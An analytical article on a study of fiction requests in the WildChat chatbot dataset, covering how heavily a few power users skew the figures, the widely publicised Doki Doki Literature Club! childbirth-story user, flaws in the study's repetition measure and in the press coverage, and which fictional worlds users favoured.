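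Still, a small share of users would account for most of the fiction conversations even if the user count were badly wrong. If each of the top 202 users was really three people, then 606 people, just under 6% of the fiction users, would account for 80% of the fiction conversations. If the 202 were really 101 people who each appeared twice, the figure would be about 1%. Scripts are a separate worry, because even correctly merged addresses could belong to a program rather than a person.

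### What did the 2% do?

Eighty per cent of the fiction subset is about 156,200 conversations, so the 202 people averaged roughly 775 each, while the other 9,880 averaged about four. The study's figure is "more than 80%", so the real gap is at least this wide.

Most fiction users had fewer than four fiction conversations. An estimated 5,669 users, or 56%, had exactly one, and the other 4,413 had two or more. Some of those counted once may have returned from an address that the researchers couldn't connect to the first.

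An average of 775 conversations is about two a day over the nearly thirteen months of data collection, though few people are likely to have been that regular. The user who kept rewriting the time-travel story was fairly close to the average for the top 2%, with more than 900 conversations in eleven months, but most of them took place in a few weeks.

The study also uses "top two percent" for a different group. Its 69% repetition rate for power users is the average for the 88 heaviest users among the 4,413 people with at least two fiction conversations. Automaton reported that 69% of the prompts from the top 2% were repetitive, which confuses the two groups and treats an average across people as a share of prompts.

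### How much of the 34% comes from them?

These 202 people's fiction conversations make up 27% of all the English conversations in the dataset. They therefore account for most of the study's other headline figure, that about a third of conversations involve fiction.

| Conversations included | Share that are fiction |
|---|---|
| All English conversations | 34% |
| All except those about *Doki Doki Literature Club!* | 31% |
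| All except the top 2%'s fiction conversations | 9% |
| One conversation per estimated user | 7.1% |

The video game *Doki Doki Literature Club!* features in the heaviest user's childbirth scenes. Software that picks out names found the game's characters in 22,381 of the fiction conversations, or 11.5%. That count includes everyone who wrote about the game, and Gupta and colleagues don't say how many of the conversations came from the heaviest user. Removing all 22,381 leaves 172,890 fiction conversations out of 551,072 conversations overall, or 31%.

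The concentration doesn't depend on one person either. Even if the heaviest user had written all 22,381, the rest of the top 2% would still account for about 77% of the remaining fiction, averaging more than 650 conversations each.

Removing the whole group's fiction has a much larger effect, leaving about 39,100 fiction conversations among 417,200, or 9%. This comparison is arguably unfair, because it removes the heaviest fiction users' stories but keeps everything from people who sent hundreds of programming questions. The one-per-user sample, which treats both kinds of heavy user alike, gives an even lower figure.

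The 7.1% is roughly the chance of getting fiction if you pick a user at random and then pick one of that person's conversations, not the share of people who ever asked for fiction. Someone who asked for one story among 20 coding questions would usually count as a non-fiction user in such a sample. If there were about 100,000 English-language users, roughly one in ten asked for fiction at least once.

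### How does this compare with the 80/20 rule?

Under the 80/20 rule, 20% of people account for 80% of a total, such as wealth, sales or complaints. The rule comes from the work of the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, and the distribution named after him provides a way to compare the rule with the study's figure of 2% of users behind 80% of stories.

In a Pareto distribution, the share of people with more than x conversations is

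(m ÷ x)^a

where m is the smallest number anyone can have, here one, and a controls how quickly the numbers of people thin out as x rises. If a is 1, half as many people have more than 200 conversations as have more than 100, and half as many again have more than 400. With a larger a, very heavy users are rarer.

To find the share of all conversations that belongs to the heaviest users, rank everyone from the top. The person who is a fraction q of the way down the list has m × q^(−1/a) conversations. Adding these up over the top fraction p, and dividing by the total for everyone, gives

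share of the top fraction p = p^(1 − 1/a)

as long as a is greater than 1. For the fiction users, p is 0.02 and the share is 0.80. Solving for a gives about 1.06. The 80/20 rule, with p at 0.20, gives about 1.16. The difference looks small, but under the 80/20 rule the top 2% would have only 58% of the conversations. Fiction use in WildChat is much more unequal than that.

The curve also fits fairly well at the bottom of the list. With a = 1.06, it implies that 52% of the users have fewer than two fiction conversations, and the real figure is 56%.

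The formula fails at the very top. Setting p to one person in 10,082 gives that person 59% of all the fiction conversations. The heaviest real user has a far smaller share. Even the conversations about *Doki Doki Literature Club!*, from all users combined, make up only 11.5%.

That test is a little too strict, because the formula describes an infinitely large population. Much of the total number of conversations belongs to people so prolific that a group of 10,000 would rarely include one. In a typical random sample of 10,082 people from the same distribution, the top person would have only about a tenth of the conversations, which is believable. But the top 2% would have less than 60%, far short of the 80% used to choose a, so the curve with a at 1.06 can't comfortably match both figures.

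The top group of real users seems to be broader, with about 200 people averaging hundreds of conversations each and nobody accounting for close to half of the total. Hicke and Tomlinson found a similar pattern when they counted the days each Copilot user was active. The counts followed a Pareto-like curve for much of the range, then fell faster at the extreme. An upper limit of some kind makes sense because users have limited time to type. The Pareto figure is useful for comparing the fiction users with the 80/20 rule, but it's a poor guide to what the single heaviest user did.

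### How should analysts count heavy users?

Whether to count conversations or people depends on the question. A company planning how many computers it needs should count every conversation, because the thousandth version of a scene takes as much computing to produce as the first. Anyone who wants to know what people use a chatbot for should give each person equal weight.

Analysts should report both figures, since many readers will want them. Gupta and colleagues do this for the overall share of fiction, though their abstract gives only the larger figure. They don't do it for the shares of fiction that are fanfiction (49%) or sexually explicit (27%), which may depend just as heavily on a few people. The missing figures would be easy to calculate from the labels they released.

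Keeping only one conversation per person throws away most of the data, so a cap is a reasonable compromise. If analysts kept at most 50 randomly chosen conversations from each person, the top 202 fiction users would contribute about 10,000 fiction conversations at most, instead of more than 156,000, and most other users wouldn't be affected. Because so many conversations come from the same people, analysts should also estimate margins of error by resampling people, not conversations.

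Research built on WildChat doesn't always do this. Potts and Sudhof drew 100,000 English conversations at random for their study of chatbot failures and describe no limit per user. If they had excluded nothing, about 27,000 of those conversations would have been fiction requests from the same 202 or so people. The real number was probably lower because Potts and Sudhof first removed explicit material, but most fiction in WildChat isn't explicit.

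This could affect their results. The most common failure they found was the "walkaway", in which a conversation goes wrong and the user leaves abruptly without complaining. Someone who starts a new session for every version of a scene produces many such conversations. Repeating the analysis with a per-user cap would show whether a few people's habits had shifted the totals.

When Hicke and Tomlinson compared light and heavy users, they averaged each person's conversations within each day, then averaged that person's days, and then averaged across people. A person who had 50 conversations in one afternoon therefore counted no more than anyone else in the same activity group.

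Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, also took account of individual users. They studied how people's phrasing of requests settles over time, using 139,535 WildChat sessions from 7,955 users, identified by address. Many of their results are averages across users. They also tested whether words that people used in their first five sessions, such as "please", tended to stick. Some people are polite and would write "please" early and late for that reason alone, so the researchers added a term to their statistical model for each user's general tendency to use the word. They still found a strong link between early and later use.

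*PromptPrint* (2026), a study of whether people's prompts reveal who wrote them, uses a stricter form of equal weighting. Its dataset has exactly 20 prompts from each of 1,034 WildChat users. The paper acknowledges that shared and changing addresses introduce errors, but argues that these errors make people harder to identify, so its results should be underestimates.

Both of these studies give heavy users less influence, but they also leave out nearly everyone else. Zhu and colleagues required at least four sessions because they couldn't track change in someone who came once. Their 7,955 users represent about 4% of the addresses in the first WildChat release, and the 1,034 in *PromptPrint* represent about 0.5%. These samples are reasonable for studying habits or writing style, but neither represents the typical visitor.

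Later WildChat data is even more lopsided. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) counted 2.64 million addresses in WildChat-4.8M and found that nearly 95% of them had a single conversation. The average was 1.8 conversations per address, with a standard deviation of 247.9. These figures are possible only if at least one address had more than 34,000 conversations, probably from a script or a large shared network. Only 837 addresses had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. A random sample of 300 of these, about 0.01% of all addresses, had 125,495 conversations, nearly 3% of the dataset.

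## What did the user with the pregnancy stories do, and how did it become news?

The most prolific fiction user in WildChat began thousands of conversations with nearly the same scene, in which a video-game character goes into labour at school. Gupta and colleagues present this person as their clearest example of an "infinite story demander". Eight days after their essay's date, two posts on X about the user had more than six million views combined.

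### The game

*Doki Doki Literature Club!* is a visual novel, a video game in which the player mostly reads text over still pictures and sometimes chooses what happens next. Team Salvato, a small developer, released it in 2017. The player joins a high-school literature club whose other members are Natsuki, Sayori, Yuri and Monika. The game looks at first like a light-hearted dating simulator but is best known for its psychological horror, according to *Where Did The 'Doki Doki Literature Club! Birthing Fanfiction' Meme Come From?* (2026), an explainer from Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet jokes.

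The game's story often ends in the same place whatever the player chooses, and some days repeat with unsettling changes. Gupta and colleagues point out that this resembles how the user kept returning to one scene. The resemblance doesn't explain why the user picked this game. Other fans had already made stories and art about a pregnant Natsuki.

### What did the user type, and what came back?

The conversations ran over several months. In them, various girls from the game are pregnant, and in most versions Natsuki unexpectedly goes into labour with her daughter, Sakura.

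Gupta and colleagues print part of one prompt, which is set out like a play, with actions in brackets. Natsuki complains that the baby is two months early. Monika panics and asks whether anyone has a phone to call an ambulance. A few lines later, Natsuki starts to say something about her body, and the prompt stops mid-sentence. The user often ended prompts this way.

The printed lines contain no request for a story, but the prompt didn't need one, because the most likely text after an unfinished sentence is the rest of it. GPT-3.5 continued from the word where the user had stopped and finished Natsuki's line. In the rest of the reply, Sayori finds a phone and dials 911, Yuri and Monika comfort their friend, and paramedics arrive and announce the birth of a healthy girl.

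The user left GPT-3.5 to write the ending, but had steered it towards much of this by writing the emergency and hinting at the rescue. Monika's question about a phone made it likely that somebody would find one, and the mention of an ambulance made paramedics likely too. Gupta and colleagues compare the phone to Chekhov's gun, the rule that a writer who shows a gun early in a play should have someone fire it later.

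The printed scene is a medical emergency and contains nothing sexual. The authors don't report how many of this user's conversations, if any, their model labelled as sexually explicit.

### Re-rolling

In role-playing games, chance often decides how strong a new character is or what the player starts with. Some players restart again and again until they get a beginning they like, which is called re-rolling. Gupta and colleagues think this user did something similar, and their account suggests a procedure with four steps:

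1. Paste the opening scene into a new conversation.
2. Read the ending that the model produces.
3. If it isn't right, open another conversation and paste the same scene again.
4. When a reply is good, add part of it to the opening scene and start again from there.

In a new conversation, the model has no record of its earlier attempts, so each reply starts from the same text.

The fourth step is the best evidence that the user was choosing among versions. The user usually changed the opening at some point, typically by working in part of the model's last reply, and the authors infer that the user had finally liked that reply. Someone who only wanted to see the scene again could have kept pasting the original opening. The authors don't report how many restarts normally came before a change, so it is hard to tell how picky the user was. The user may also have pasted the text to carry the story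 further than a single short reply allowed, though replying in the same conversation would have been easier.

If the authors are right, the headlines about thousands of "fanfics" are slightly misleading, because many of the conversations would be rejected attempts at a much smaller number of stories. Once the user adds part of a reply to the opening, the next prompt is partly the model's work, so some lines in the prompt that the authors print may have come from GPT-3.5.

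### How much of the data was this one person?

Gupta and colleagues say "thousands" but give no exact number. If there were 5,000 conversations in six months, that would be about 27 a day.

The nearest published figure is a rough count of 22,381 fiction conversations (11.5%), from all users, that mention the game's characters. Software looked for names in only the first three exchanges of each conversation, and the researchers then matched the most common names to games, books and shows by hand. The names for this game were Natsuki, Sayori, Yuri and Monika. Yuri and Monika are ordinary first names, and Natsuki is also the surname of the hero of *Re:Zero*, a Japanese fantasy series. The researchers don't say whether one name was enough to count a conversation. If it was, some of the 22,381 are unrelated to the game.

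Still, the game's first place in the ranking depends on heavy use. When the researchers kept only one conversation from each estimated user, the game fell far down the list.

### How did the story spread?

The essay is dated 24 June 2026. ITmedia, a Japanese technology news site, seems to have been the first outlet to write about the user, since two of the English-language reports credit it. Automaton, a games site that publishes in Japanese and English, followed on 1 July.

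Know Your Meme's *Doki Doki Literature Club! Birthing Fanfiction / Extreme Outlier ChatGPT User* (2026) describes how the story spread. Automaton's English account on X shared its article, and the post had 1.9 million views within a day. Dexerto, which covers games and internet culture, posted about the study the same day and got 4.4 million views. Both posts included a picture of the childbirth scene from the essay, so people could read the user's own words without opening either article. Someone joked in a reply to Dexerto that the person was "living among us" and "probably mortified", and the reply got about 60,000 likes within a day.

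One X user mocked the machine's role, complaining that this sort of thing ought to be "handcrafted". Another adapted an old internet joke about a man who eats so many spiders that he skews the average, and concluded that the ChatGPT user was an outlier who "should not have been counted". The one-per-user sample rests on similar reasoning, since it keeps prolific users from dominating the results.

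Larger outlets followed, including PC Gamer, whose article *Researchers studying ChatGPT conversations surprised to find one power user* also credited ITmedia. Its writer, Jody Macgregor, noticed that the user had skewed the ranking of games and shows, which other reports didn't mention. Macgregor ended by calling AI fan fiction "inherently isolated and masturbatory" compared with the kind that fans share. The American technology site Futurism also covered the user, in an article whose web address includes the words "degenerate ChatGPT user".

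By then reporters were summarising one another. InternetUA's *Вчені знайшли найдивнішого користувача ChatGPT* (2026), whose title means "Scientists have found the strangest ChatGPT user", is a Ukrainian summary of an RBC-Ukraine summary of Futurism's article. It appeared on 10 July, the same day as the IBTimes UK report, which described "a bizarre new class of power user" under a picture it labelled as AI-generated. The study ranked people by their number of conversations and did not measure strangeness.

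### What did the reports get wrong?

Most of the coverage got the outline right, but its best-known error is a misquotation. Automaton wrote that the paper "dubs this user an extreme outlier", and put the phrase "extreme outlier" in quotation marks when it shared the article. Know Your Meme attributed the same words to the researchers and used them in the title of its entry, so the misquotation became the user's nickname. The June version of the essay has "a particularly prolific outlier" and, in another passage, "extremely prolific power users". Someone may have combined the two phrases, or the wording may have changed in translation through Japanese.

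The difference in wording is small, but in the same sentence Gupta and colleagues add that many other prolific users asked for similar kinds of fiction in a similar way. They chose this person as an example of a habit they saw across the heaviest users. Automaton kept that point, but Know Your Meme reversed it, saying that the researchers had identified several "statistically unusual users" whose habits differed from everyone else's.

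Other mistakes were smaller. *Qué revela el mayor estudio sobre ficción creada con ChatGPT* (2026), a Spanish-language report, credited Cornell University instead of the University of Colorado Boulder. *Поклонник Doki Doki Literature Club! сгенерировал через ChatGPT более 1 000 рассказов*, on the Russian games site PlayGround.ru, gave the story count in its headline as "more than 1,000", which is true but understates the total.

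| Claim | Who made it | What Gupta and colleagues wrote |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers were surprised to find the user | PC Gamer | They mention no surprise |
| All the stories have Natsuki going into labour | Dexerto, in a post that Know Your Meme reproduces | Most of them do |
| Every prompt broke off mid-scream | Know Your Meme | Many broke off mid-sentence |
| It was the same story every time | Know Your Meme | The story was the same or nearly identical, and the user revised it |
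| The game had 22,381 "mentions" | Automaton | 22,381 conversations named its characters |
| Users who repeat a story mostly want endless variations | InternetUA | They suggest that users enjoy the variations but "don't know this for sure" |

Most of the errors in the table make the user look a little more mechanical and obsessed than the essay does. "Most" became "all", "many" became "every", and a suggestion about motives became a finding.

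### Was it fair to make one user famous?

Very little is known about this person. Gupta and colleagues give no age, sex or country, and they can't say why the user wanted the stories or whether anyone else read them. Even the idea that this was one person depends on how they grouped network addresses. Commenters on Automaton's article nonetheless called the user "he" and assumed the interest was sexual.

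The same commenters argued about consent. One thought the worst part was that the chatbot had explicitly warned the user that researchers would share the conversations, and another replied that this was the best part. A third was alarmed that researchers could read people's chats at all. Someone answered that this was fine if the warning was clear and not buried in long terms of service.

There is a reasonable defence of the essay. WildChat's second consent screen gave a clear warning, nobody in the coverage named the user, and a study of repetition needs at least one example. The essay also describes the stories without sneering at them.

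The defence doesn't justify the ridicule. A person who lets researchers publish a chat accepts that some strangers may read it, but hardly anyone clicking "OK" in 2023 would have expected a games site to show their scene to millions of people as a joke. Anonymity limits the damage, but the user would recognise the scene, and so would any friend who had seen it. The user also can't correct a mistake, or object to being called a degenerate, without giving up the anonymity.

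Gupta and colleagues cite earlier scholars' warnings that even material people post publicly can hurt them "if exposed to the wrong audience". But the ridicule in July 2026 suggests Gupta and colleagues underestimated the risk to this user.

It would have been hard to avoid entirely. Rewording the prompt would have done little, because anyone who knew the game and the premise could have searched the public data for the original. The authors would have had to leave the game's name out of the portrait, losing the comparison with its repeating days but keeping their point about repetition. Even then, the game would have topped their ranking of fictional worlds, and a curious reporter could have worked out why.

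Journalists could limit the harm more easily by reporting the pattern and leaving out the scene. Outlook Respawn's *Study Finds AI Fiction Is Dominated by Power Users* came close to this. The Indian games site opened with the finding that a small group produced most of the fiction, then introduced the anonymous user as someone who had asked for thousands of variations on one prompt.

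## Why do heavy users ask for the same story again and again?

Gupta and colleagues found repetition among the heaviest users generally, although coverage of the childbirth scenes treated it as one person's oddity. Their evidence that heavy users repeat themselves is good, but their measure probably exaggerates how much these users differ from everyone else. Their evidence about motives is much weaker.

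### Cyclers and demanders

Infinite story demanders, such as the *Doki Doki Literature Club!* user, stay with one story for months. Story cyclers move on but often return later to similar characters and themes. The study describes the two profiles as overlapping. It sets no minimum period or number of versions for either and doesn't report how many users fit each one.

They took the idea of such profiles from a study of audiobooks. In *Reading Audio Readers* (2024), Berglund, a literary scholar at Uppsala University in Sweden, examined records from the streaming service Storytel. According to Uppsala University's *New book highlights impact of streamed reading* (2024), the records cover almost half a million Swedish users and around 500 books. They include 74 million listening sessions, and Berglund could see what each user played hour by hour for a year.

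Gupta and colleagues summarise three of Berglund's groups. "Swappers" start many books but spend little time on most of them. "Superusers" get through many books and spend a lot of time listening. "Repeaters" play the same books over and over. One repeater played Stieg Larsson's *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo* trilogy in order, again and again, averaging more than five hours a day. Berglund calls the three groups "outliers" in his chapter on them, so he wasn't describing typical listeners either.

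The fiction team compares demanders to repeaters and cyclers to swappers. Demanders resemble repeaters, except that a repeater hears the same words each time. Cyclers are a poor match for swappers, because a swapper abandons most books quickly, while a cycler may ask for thirty versions of a story before moving on. The two people the team portrays at length also look like superusers, a group with no counterpart in the new scheme.

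### How the researchers measured repetition

The researchers compared only the opening prompt of each fiction conversation. As in the merging of addresses, they turned the prompts into lists of numbers, or vectors, and grouped them with DBSCAN. They used a small language model called MiniLM to make the vectors. Each vector can be pictured as an arrow, and prompts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The researchers measured the gap between two arrows by cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 when the arrows point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

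DBSCAN treated two prompts as neighbours if their distance was at most 0.1, an angle of about 26 degrees. Two neighbours were enough to form a cluster. The limit applies between neighbours, not across the whole cluster, according to scikit-learn's documentation page *sklearn.cluster.DBSCAN*, which describes its free version of the method. If someone changes a story slightly every day, each version can be a neighbour of the one before, so all of them can end up in one cluster even if the last has little in common with the first.

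The researchers then calculated a repetition rate for each user:

repetition rate = 1 − (number of clusters ÷ number of fiction conversations)

For a user with ten fiction conversations whose opening prompts fall into three clusters, the rate is 1 − 3/10, or 70%. In effect, the first prompt in each cluster counts as new and the other seven count as repeats.

The rate is 70% whether the clusters contain four, three and three prompts or six, two and two, and whether the user finished one story before starting the next or kept switching between them. So the rate doesn't distinguish cyclers from demanders. Someone who spent a hundred conversations on each of nine stories would have a rate of 99%, and someone who spent all 900 on one story would have a rate of 99.9%. To tell the profiles apart, the researchers had to look at when each cluster of prompts appeared.

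| Group | People | Average repetition rate |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated users with at least two fiction conversations | 4,413 | 42% |
| Top 2% of that group | 88 | 69% |
| Ten most prolific estimated users | 10 | 85% |

### Does heavier use really mean more repetition?

The rates rise steeply with use, partly because a user's first prompt can't be a repeat. A user with two conversations therefore can't score above 50%, even if both prompts are identical. The ceiling is 75% with four conversations, 90% with ten, and nearly 100% with several hundred.

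Suppose that, after their first prompt, every user had a 69% chance of reusing an old prompt each time, however many conversations they had. Their expected scores would still differ.

| Fiction conversations | Highest possible rate | Expected rate with the same habit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 35% |
| 4 | 75% | 52% |
| 10 | 90% | 62% |
| 775 | 99.9% | 69% |

If all 4,413 users had the same habits, their average would depend on how many of them had only two or three conversations, which the essay doesn't report. Assuming a Pareto curve in which 2% of users have 80% of the conversations, the average would be about 48%, compared with the actual 42%. On that rough estimate, about 21 of the 27 percentage points between the average user and the top 2% could appear without any difference in habits.

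The ceiling can't explain the further rise from 69% to 85%, because it is close to 100% for both groups. Volume may still contribute, because people can run out of new favourites even if their taste never changes. Someone who picks at random from 20 favourite stories would repeat one in about 20% of their first ten conversations, 80% of their first hundred and 98% of their first thousand. A fairer comparison would take ten random conversations from each user who had at least ten, and check whether the heaviest users still repeated themselves more.

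Merging addresses adds to the problem among light users. Suppose two addresses in Ohio each sent one fiction prompt. If the prompts were near-copies, the researchers merged the addresses into one user with two conversations and a repetition rate of 50%, the maximum. If the prompts differed, the addresses stayed separate, and neither had enough conversations to be included in the average. The merging absorbed 2,865 addresses, so it could have raised the 42% noticeably.

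There is also a question about prompts that resemble no others. The scikit-learn version of DBSCAN doesn't put them in clusters of their own, but gives them all the same label, −1, meaning noise. An analyst then has to decide how to count them. For a user who sent ten completely unrelated prompts, the choice makes an enormous difference:

- If each unmatched prompt counts as its own cluster, the rate is 0%, which is correct.
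- If all of them together count as one cluster, the rate is 90%.
- If they don't count as clusters at all, the rate is 100%.

Gupta and colleagues don't specify their rule or which version of DBSCAN they used. The third option is unlikely given the 42% average, because that option would give a perfect score to many casual users who had never repeated anything. The second is still possible. The team's released code should show what they did, and it is worth checking before reusing the 42% or 69%.

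Even a correct count would include some repetition that has little to do with stories, because long pasted instructions such as "Narotica" can make a user look repetitive even when every scenario is new. But the measure covers only the opening prompt, so it misses any repetition within a conversation.

The repetition is still real. The prompts printed in the paper are plainly versions of the same stories, and two of the most prolific users went back to theirs dozens or thousands of times. But it is unclear how unusual heavy users are in this respect. Someone who asked for only three stories, two of them the same, may have had the same habit but less time to pursue it.

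### The Meredith Lexington stories

Gupta and colleagues give the example of a story cycler who wrote prompts about Meredith Lexington, a news editor in Los Angeles who wants to undo her parents' forced marriage. She travels back to 1994 with Andrew Bennett, a journalist from Brooklyn who is trying to solve a murder, and becomes a teenager at her mother's school. The researchers compare the plot to *Back to the Future*.

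One version of the prompt is 182 words long, compared with a median of 103 for opening prompts in the fiction subset. It includes the characters, their jobs, the main events and a scarf that Meredith buys at a market. The user also asked for dialogue but didn't specify what anyone should talk about. GPT-3.5 replied with a 679-word story that begins just after Meredith has bought the scarf and includes almost every detail from the prompt. The model added the descriptions, the characters' thoughts and a conversation in which Meredith tells her teenage mother that she comes from the future.

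The user asked for dozens of nearly identical versions in four or five sessions over a couple of weeks. In some, the scarf is magical. In another, Meredith wants to meet both parents when they were young because she is jealous of her father. The user also added an ending to the murder plot, in which Andrew discovers that his own father is the killer. Sometimes the user continued a story instead of restarting it. One follow-up gives Meredith and Andrew a son, Peyton, who hears about their adventure when he is older.

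These stories were a small part of what the user asked for in more than 900 conversations, some of which the authors reconstruct in order. The user requested a poem about blue skies one evening, then began the first Meredith session near midnight and continued it for almost an hour. More Meredith prompts followed the next morning. A day later the user asked for a fake news article about a purple McDonald's milkshake that poisons its customers. About a week after that, the user requested fanfiction based on the Korean television drama *Reply 1988*, then sent thirteen Meredith prompts in a row, and a few hours later asked for an article about snow in a Philippine city.

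The actor Matthew Broderick appears in more than 200 of the conversations, sometimes as the subject of an invented article and once as the secret father of a character called Paige. Secrets about parents also appear in the Meredith stories, so the topic may change less than it seems to.

This person seems less fixated than the label "power user" suggests. The paper doesn't give the user's own repetition rate, but at the heavy users' average of 69%, 900 conversations would still include about 280 distinct prompts, more story ideas than most people have in a year. If each conversation contained one reply as long as the 679-word example, the user received about 610,000 words in eleven months, roughly the length of three Harry Potter novels. At an ordinary narration speed of 150 words a minute, the person who kept replaying the Larsson trilogy would have heard that much in two weeks.

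### What could explain it?

The simplest explanation is that users dislike the story they get and try again. The Meredith prompts fit this well, because the user kept adding information that would have changed the next version. The *Doki Doki Literature Club!* user's re-rolling also fits well. Someone who works this way is rather like a writer working through drafts, except that the model writes them.

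A user can be dissatisfied even if the model didn't do badly, because they may discover what they want only after seeing a version without it. But someone trying to get one story right should eventually stop, either because a version succeeded or because the model clearly couldn't write it. Thousands of attempts over several months are harder to explain this way, unless the user was working on many stories that all began with the same scene.

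Gupta and colleagues favor the explanation that much of the repetition comes from pleasure in variation. They draw on Janet Murray's 1997 book *Hamlet on the Holodeck*, which describes "multiform stories" that present several incompatible versions of events side by side. In the film *Groundhog Day*, for instance, a man relives the same day many times, and it goes differently each time. Murray argued that only a computer could fully exploit this kind of story. A chatbot can write the other endings that a reader of a printed book might imagine.

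The idea fits a habit of keeping the same opening and letting the model finish the story. But the stories may have varied less than the comparison implies. Microsoft's *Sui Generis*, the code page for a study of plot diversity, reports that stories by GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 often repeated plot elements across attempts. Each time a prompt is rerun, the model chooses mostly from the most likely continuations. A user who restarted a labour scene a hundred times may have seen an ambulance arrive every time, though different people called it.

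Heavy users may have liked the sameness. Berglund's chapter describes repeaters as "entering the comfort zone", and he suggests that returning to a familiar fictional world can help people relax or feel good. Gupta and colleagues cite his repeaters in support of their argument, but an audiobook is the same every time, so his evidence supports pleasure in familiarity, not pleasure in seeing what changes. It is also a reason to be careful about inferring motives from logs. Many of Storytel's users listen late at night and set the app to stop after a fixed time, and Berglund concludes that they have fallen asleep, so the repeaters may have slept through some of the hours logged.

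The work of psychologist Ed O'Brien falls somewhere between the two ideas. Gupta and colleagues cite his research on "repeat consumption", such as rewatching a film or returning to a museum. He argues that a repeated experience may be less repetitive than people expect. Viewers notice things they missed the first time. If that applies to a film that never changes, it could easily apply to a story with new dialogue in every version. But O'Brien didn't study chatbots, and people can enjoy seeing a film twice without wanting to see it a thousand times.

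WildChat's timestamps could help separate rejected drafts from enjoyed ones. The average reply is 385 words, which takes about a minute and a half to read. A user who usually restarted within a few seconds was probably discarding replies before finishing them, while one who waited a couple of minutes at least had time to read to the end. The study doesn't report these intervals, or how often people sent an identical prompt rather than a revised one. The second figure would be just as useful, because the repetition rate counts both kinds of prompt as repeats.

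Compulsion is a more worrying possibility. Gupta and colleagues quote an August 2025 Reddit post by someone "extremely addicted to ai story generators", who wrote "I can't stop" and described spending a whole week generating stories. Several commenters recognised the feeling. The post's title begins "I enjoy neither writing nor reading", so not everyone who does this is a keen reader. The poster liked steering events towards a chosen outcome with almost no effort.

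These accounts show that some people feel unable to stop. They don't show how common this is, because people who feel that way are more likely to post about it, and people use the word "addicted" loosely. They also aren't evidence about the people in WildChat, whose conversations ended more than a year before the post. Compulsion normally involves wanting to stop and failing, or carrying on despite harm to work, sleep or relationships. A log of 900 conversations doesn't record any of that. The authors nonetheless think it likely that power users elsewhere are "compulsively generating fiction", which is a stronger claim than their data support.

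Some of the repetition may have more mundane causes. Returning visitors without an account may have had no saved chat to reopen and had to paste the story in again. Habit could also contribute. In the data that Zhu and colleagues studied, phrases that users tried early recurred 5 to 50 times more often later, but the same users applied those phrases to a much wider range of tasks. Habit might therefore explain why so many prompts start with "Make a story about", but not why Meredith Lexington keeps appearing in them.

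Zhu and colleagues also found that people started experimenting with their wording again when they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Researchers could check whether heavy fiction users did the same with their stories. Users who took their old scenes straight to the new model may have been hoping for a better version, while those who dropped them may have cared less about them than the size of the logs suggests.

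Revision has the best direct evidence, because users changed their prompts and reused parts of replies. Seeking comfort and enjoying variations are also plausible motives, and a person could move between all three in an evening. Compulsion may well affect some users, but they can't be identified from the WildChat data.

### What would interviews add?

Gupta and colleagues call for interviews, surveys and ethnographic research, which involves spending time with people and observing what they do. They can't contact the people in WildChat, so they would have to recruit other heavy users, perhaps through forums such as the one with the Reddit post. Volunteers from a forum may be unusually enthusiastic or worried.

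People often explain their habits badly, so asking them in general terms why they repeat stories probably wouldn't be enough. It would be better to ask volunteers to bring their chat histories and go through a run of similar prompts with a researcher. They could point out which replies they read to the end, which they saved or showed to a friend, and what was wrong with the rest. Researchers could also ask whether the volunteers had tried to cut down and whether they slept less because of the stories.

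Researchers should also ask why each run of requests ended. One person may have finally got the right version, another may have become bored, and a third may have forced themselves to quit, but the logs would look the same in all three cases.

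## What kinds of stories did people ask for?

Romance, time travel, vampires and happy endings are common in the fiction WildChat's users requested, and about half of the requests borrow from an existing work. Gupta and colleagues think many users wanted predictable stories, which makes it harder to judge how good the chatbots' fiction was.

### Fanfiction, erotica and "toxic" conversations

| Label | Conversations | Share of the fiction subset |
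|---|---|---|
| Fanfiction | 95,450 | 49% |
| Toxic | 67,744 | 35% |
| Sexually explicit | 52,231 | 27% |

The explicit and fanfiction labels overlap, but Gupta and colleagues don't report by how much. The share of the fiction that was neither explicit nor based on an existing work would be 24% if none of the explicit conversations were fanfiction, and 51% if all of them were.

The "toxic" label came from WildChat's makers, not from o4-mini, the model that sorted the conversations for this study. They had already applied it with two automatic filters, OpenAI's moderation tool and a free program called Detoxify. If either filter flagged a single message, the whole conversation counted as toxic. The filters check for sexual content, threats, insults and similar material, and they can't reliably distinguish a user's threat from one made by a villain in the user's story.

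Fiction makes up 34% of the English conversations but 71% of those labelled toxic. Outside fiction, only about 7% of conversations have that label. Much of the difference probably comes from erotica, and it doesn't mean that people who wanted stories were unusually hostile. At least 15,500 of the toxic fiction conversations aren't labelled explicit, but some of those may be fight scenes or arguments between characters.

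Heavy users affect the fanfiction figure too. If every conversation that mentions the *Doki Doki Literature Club!* characters is fanfiction, removing those conversations lowers fanfiction's share from 49% to 42%.

Gupta and colleagues think fanfiction suits language models because fans already enjoy changing a familiar story in many ways. Fanfiction also requires less description than a story with invented characters. A user can just type "Sasuke" because the model has already learned his looks, history and enemies from its training data.

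### The favourite fictional worlds

Four fictional worlds came up most often in the researchers' count of character names.

| Fictional world | What it is | Names the researchers matched | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Doki Doki Literature Club!* | Video game | Natsuki, Sayori, Yuri, Monika | 22,381 |
| *Freedom Planet* | Video game with animal heroes | Lilac, Milla, Carol | 5,204 |
| *League of Legends* | Online battle game | Ahri, Sona, Syndra | 4,514 |
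| *Naruto* | Japanese comic about a young ninja | Naruto, Sasuke | 4,342 |

These four account for at most 38% of the fanfiction, so most of it is about something else.

The most popular worlds on the fanfiction website AO3 are mainly Western, such as Harry Potter, Star Wars and Marvel. Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference between AO3 and ChatGPT mostly to heavy users who kept returning to the same few worlds, rather than to a difference in taste. In the one-per-user sample, *Game of Thrones* and Pokémon join *Naruto* and *Freedom Planet* near the top, replacing *Doki Doki Literature Club!*. The researchers don't give the counts for this ranking.

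*Freedom Planet* surprisingly remains when only one conversation per user is kept, though it is much less famous than the other three. It may have had many separate fans among WildChat's users. But Carol is also an ordinary first name and lilac is a flower. Keeping one conversation per user wouldn't remove unrelated stories about women called Carol, and might even make them more prominent, because they would come from many different people.

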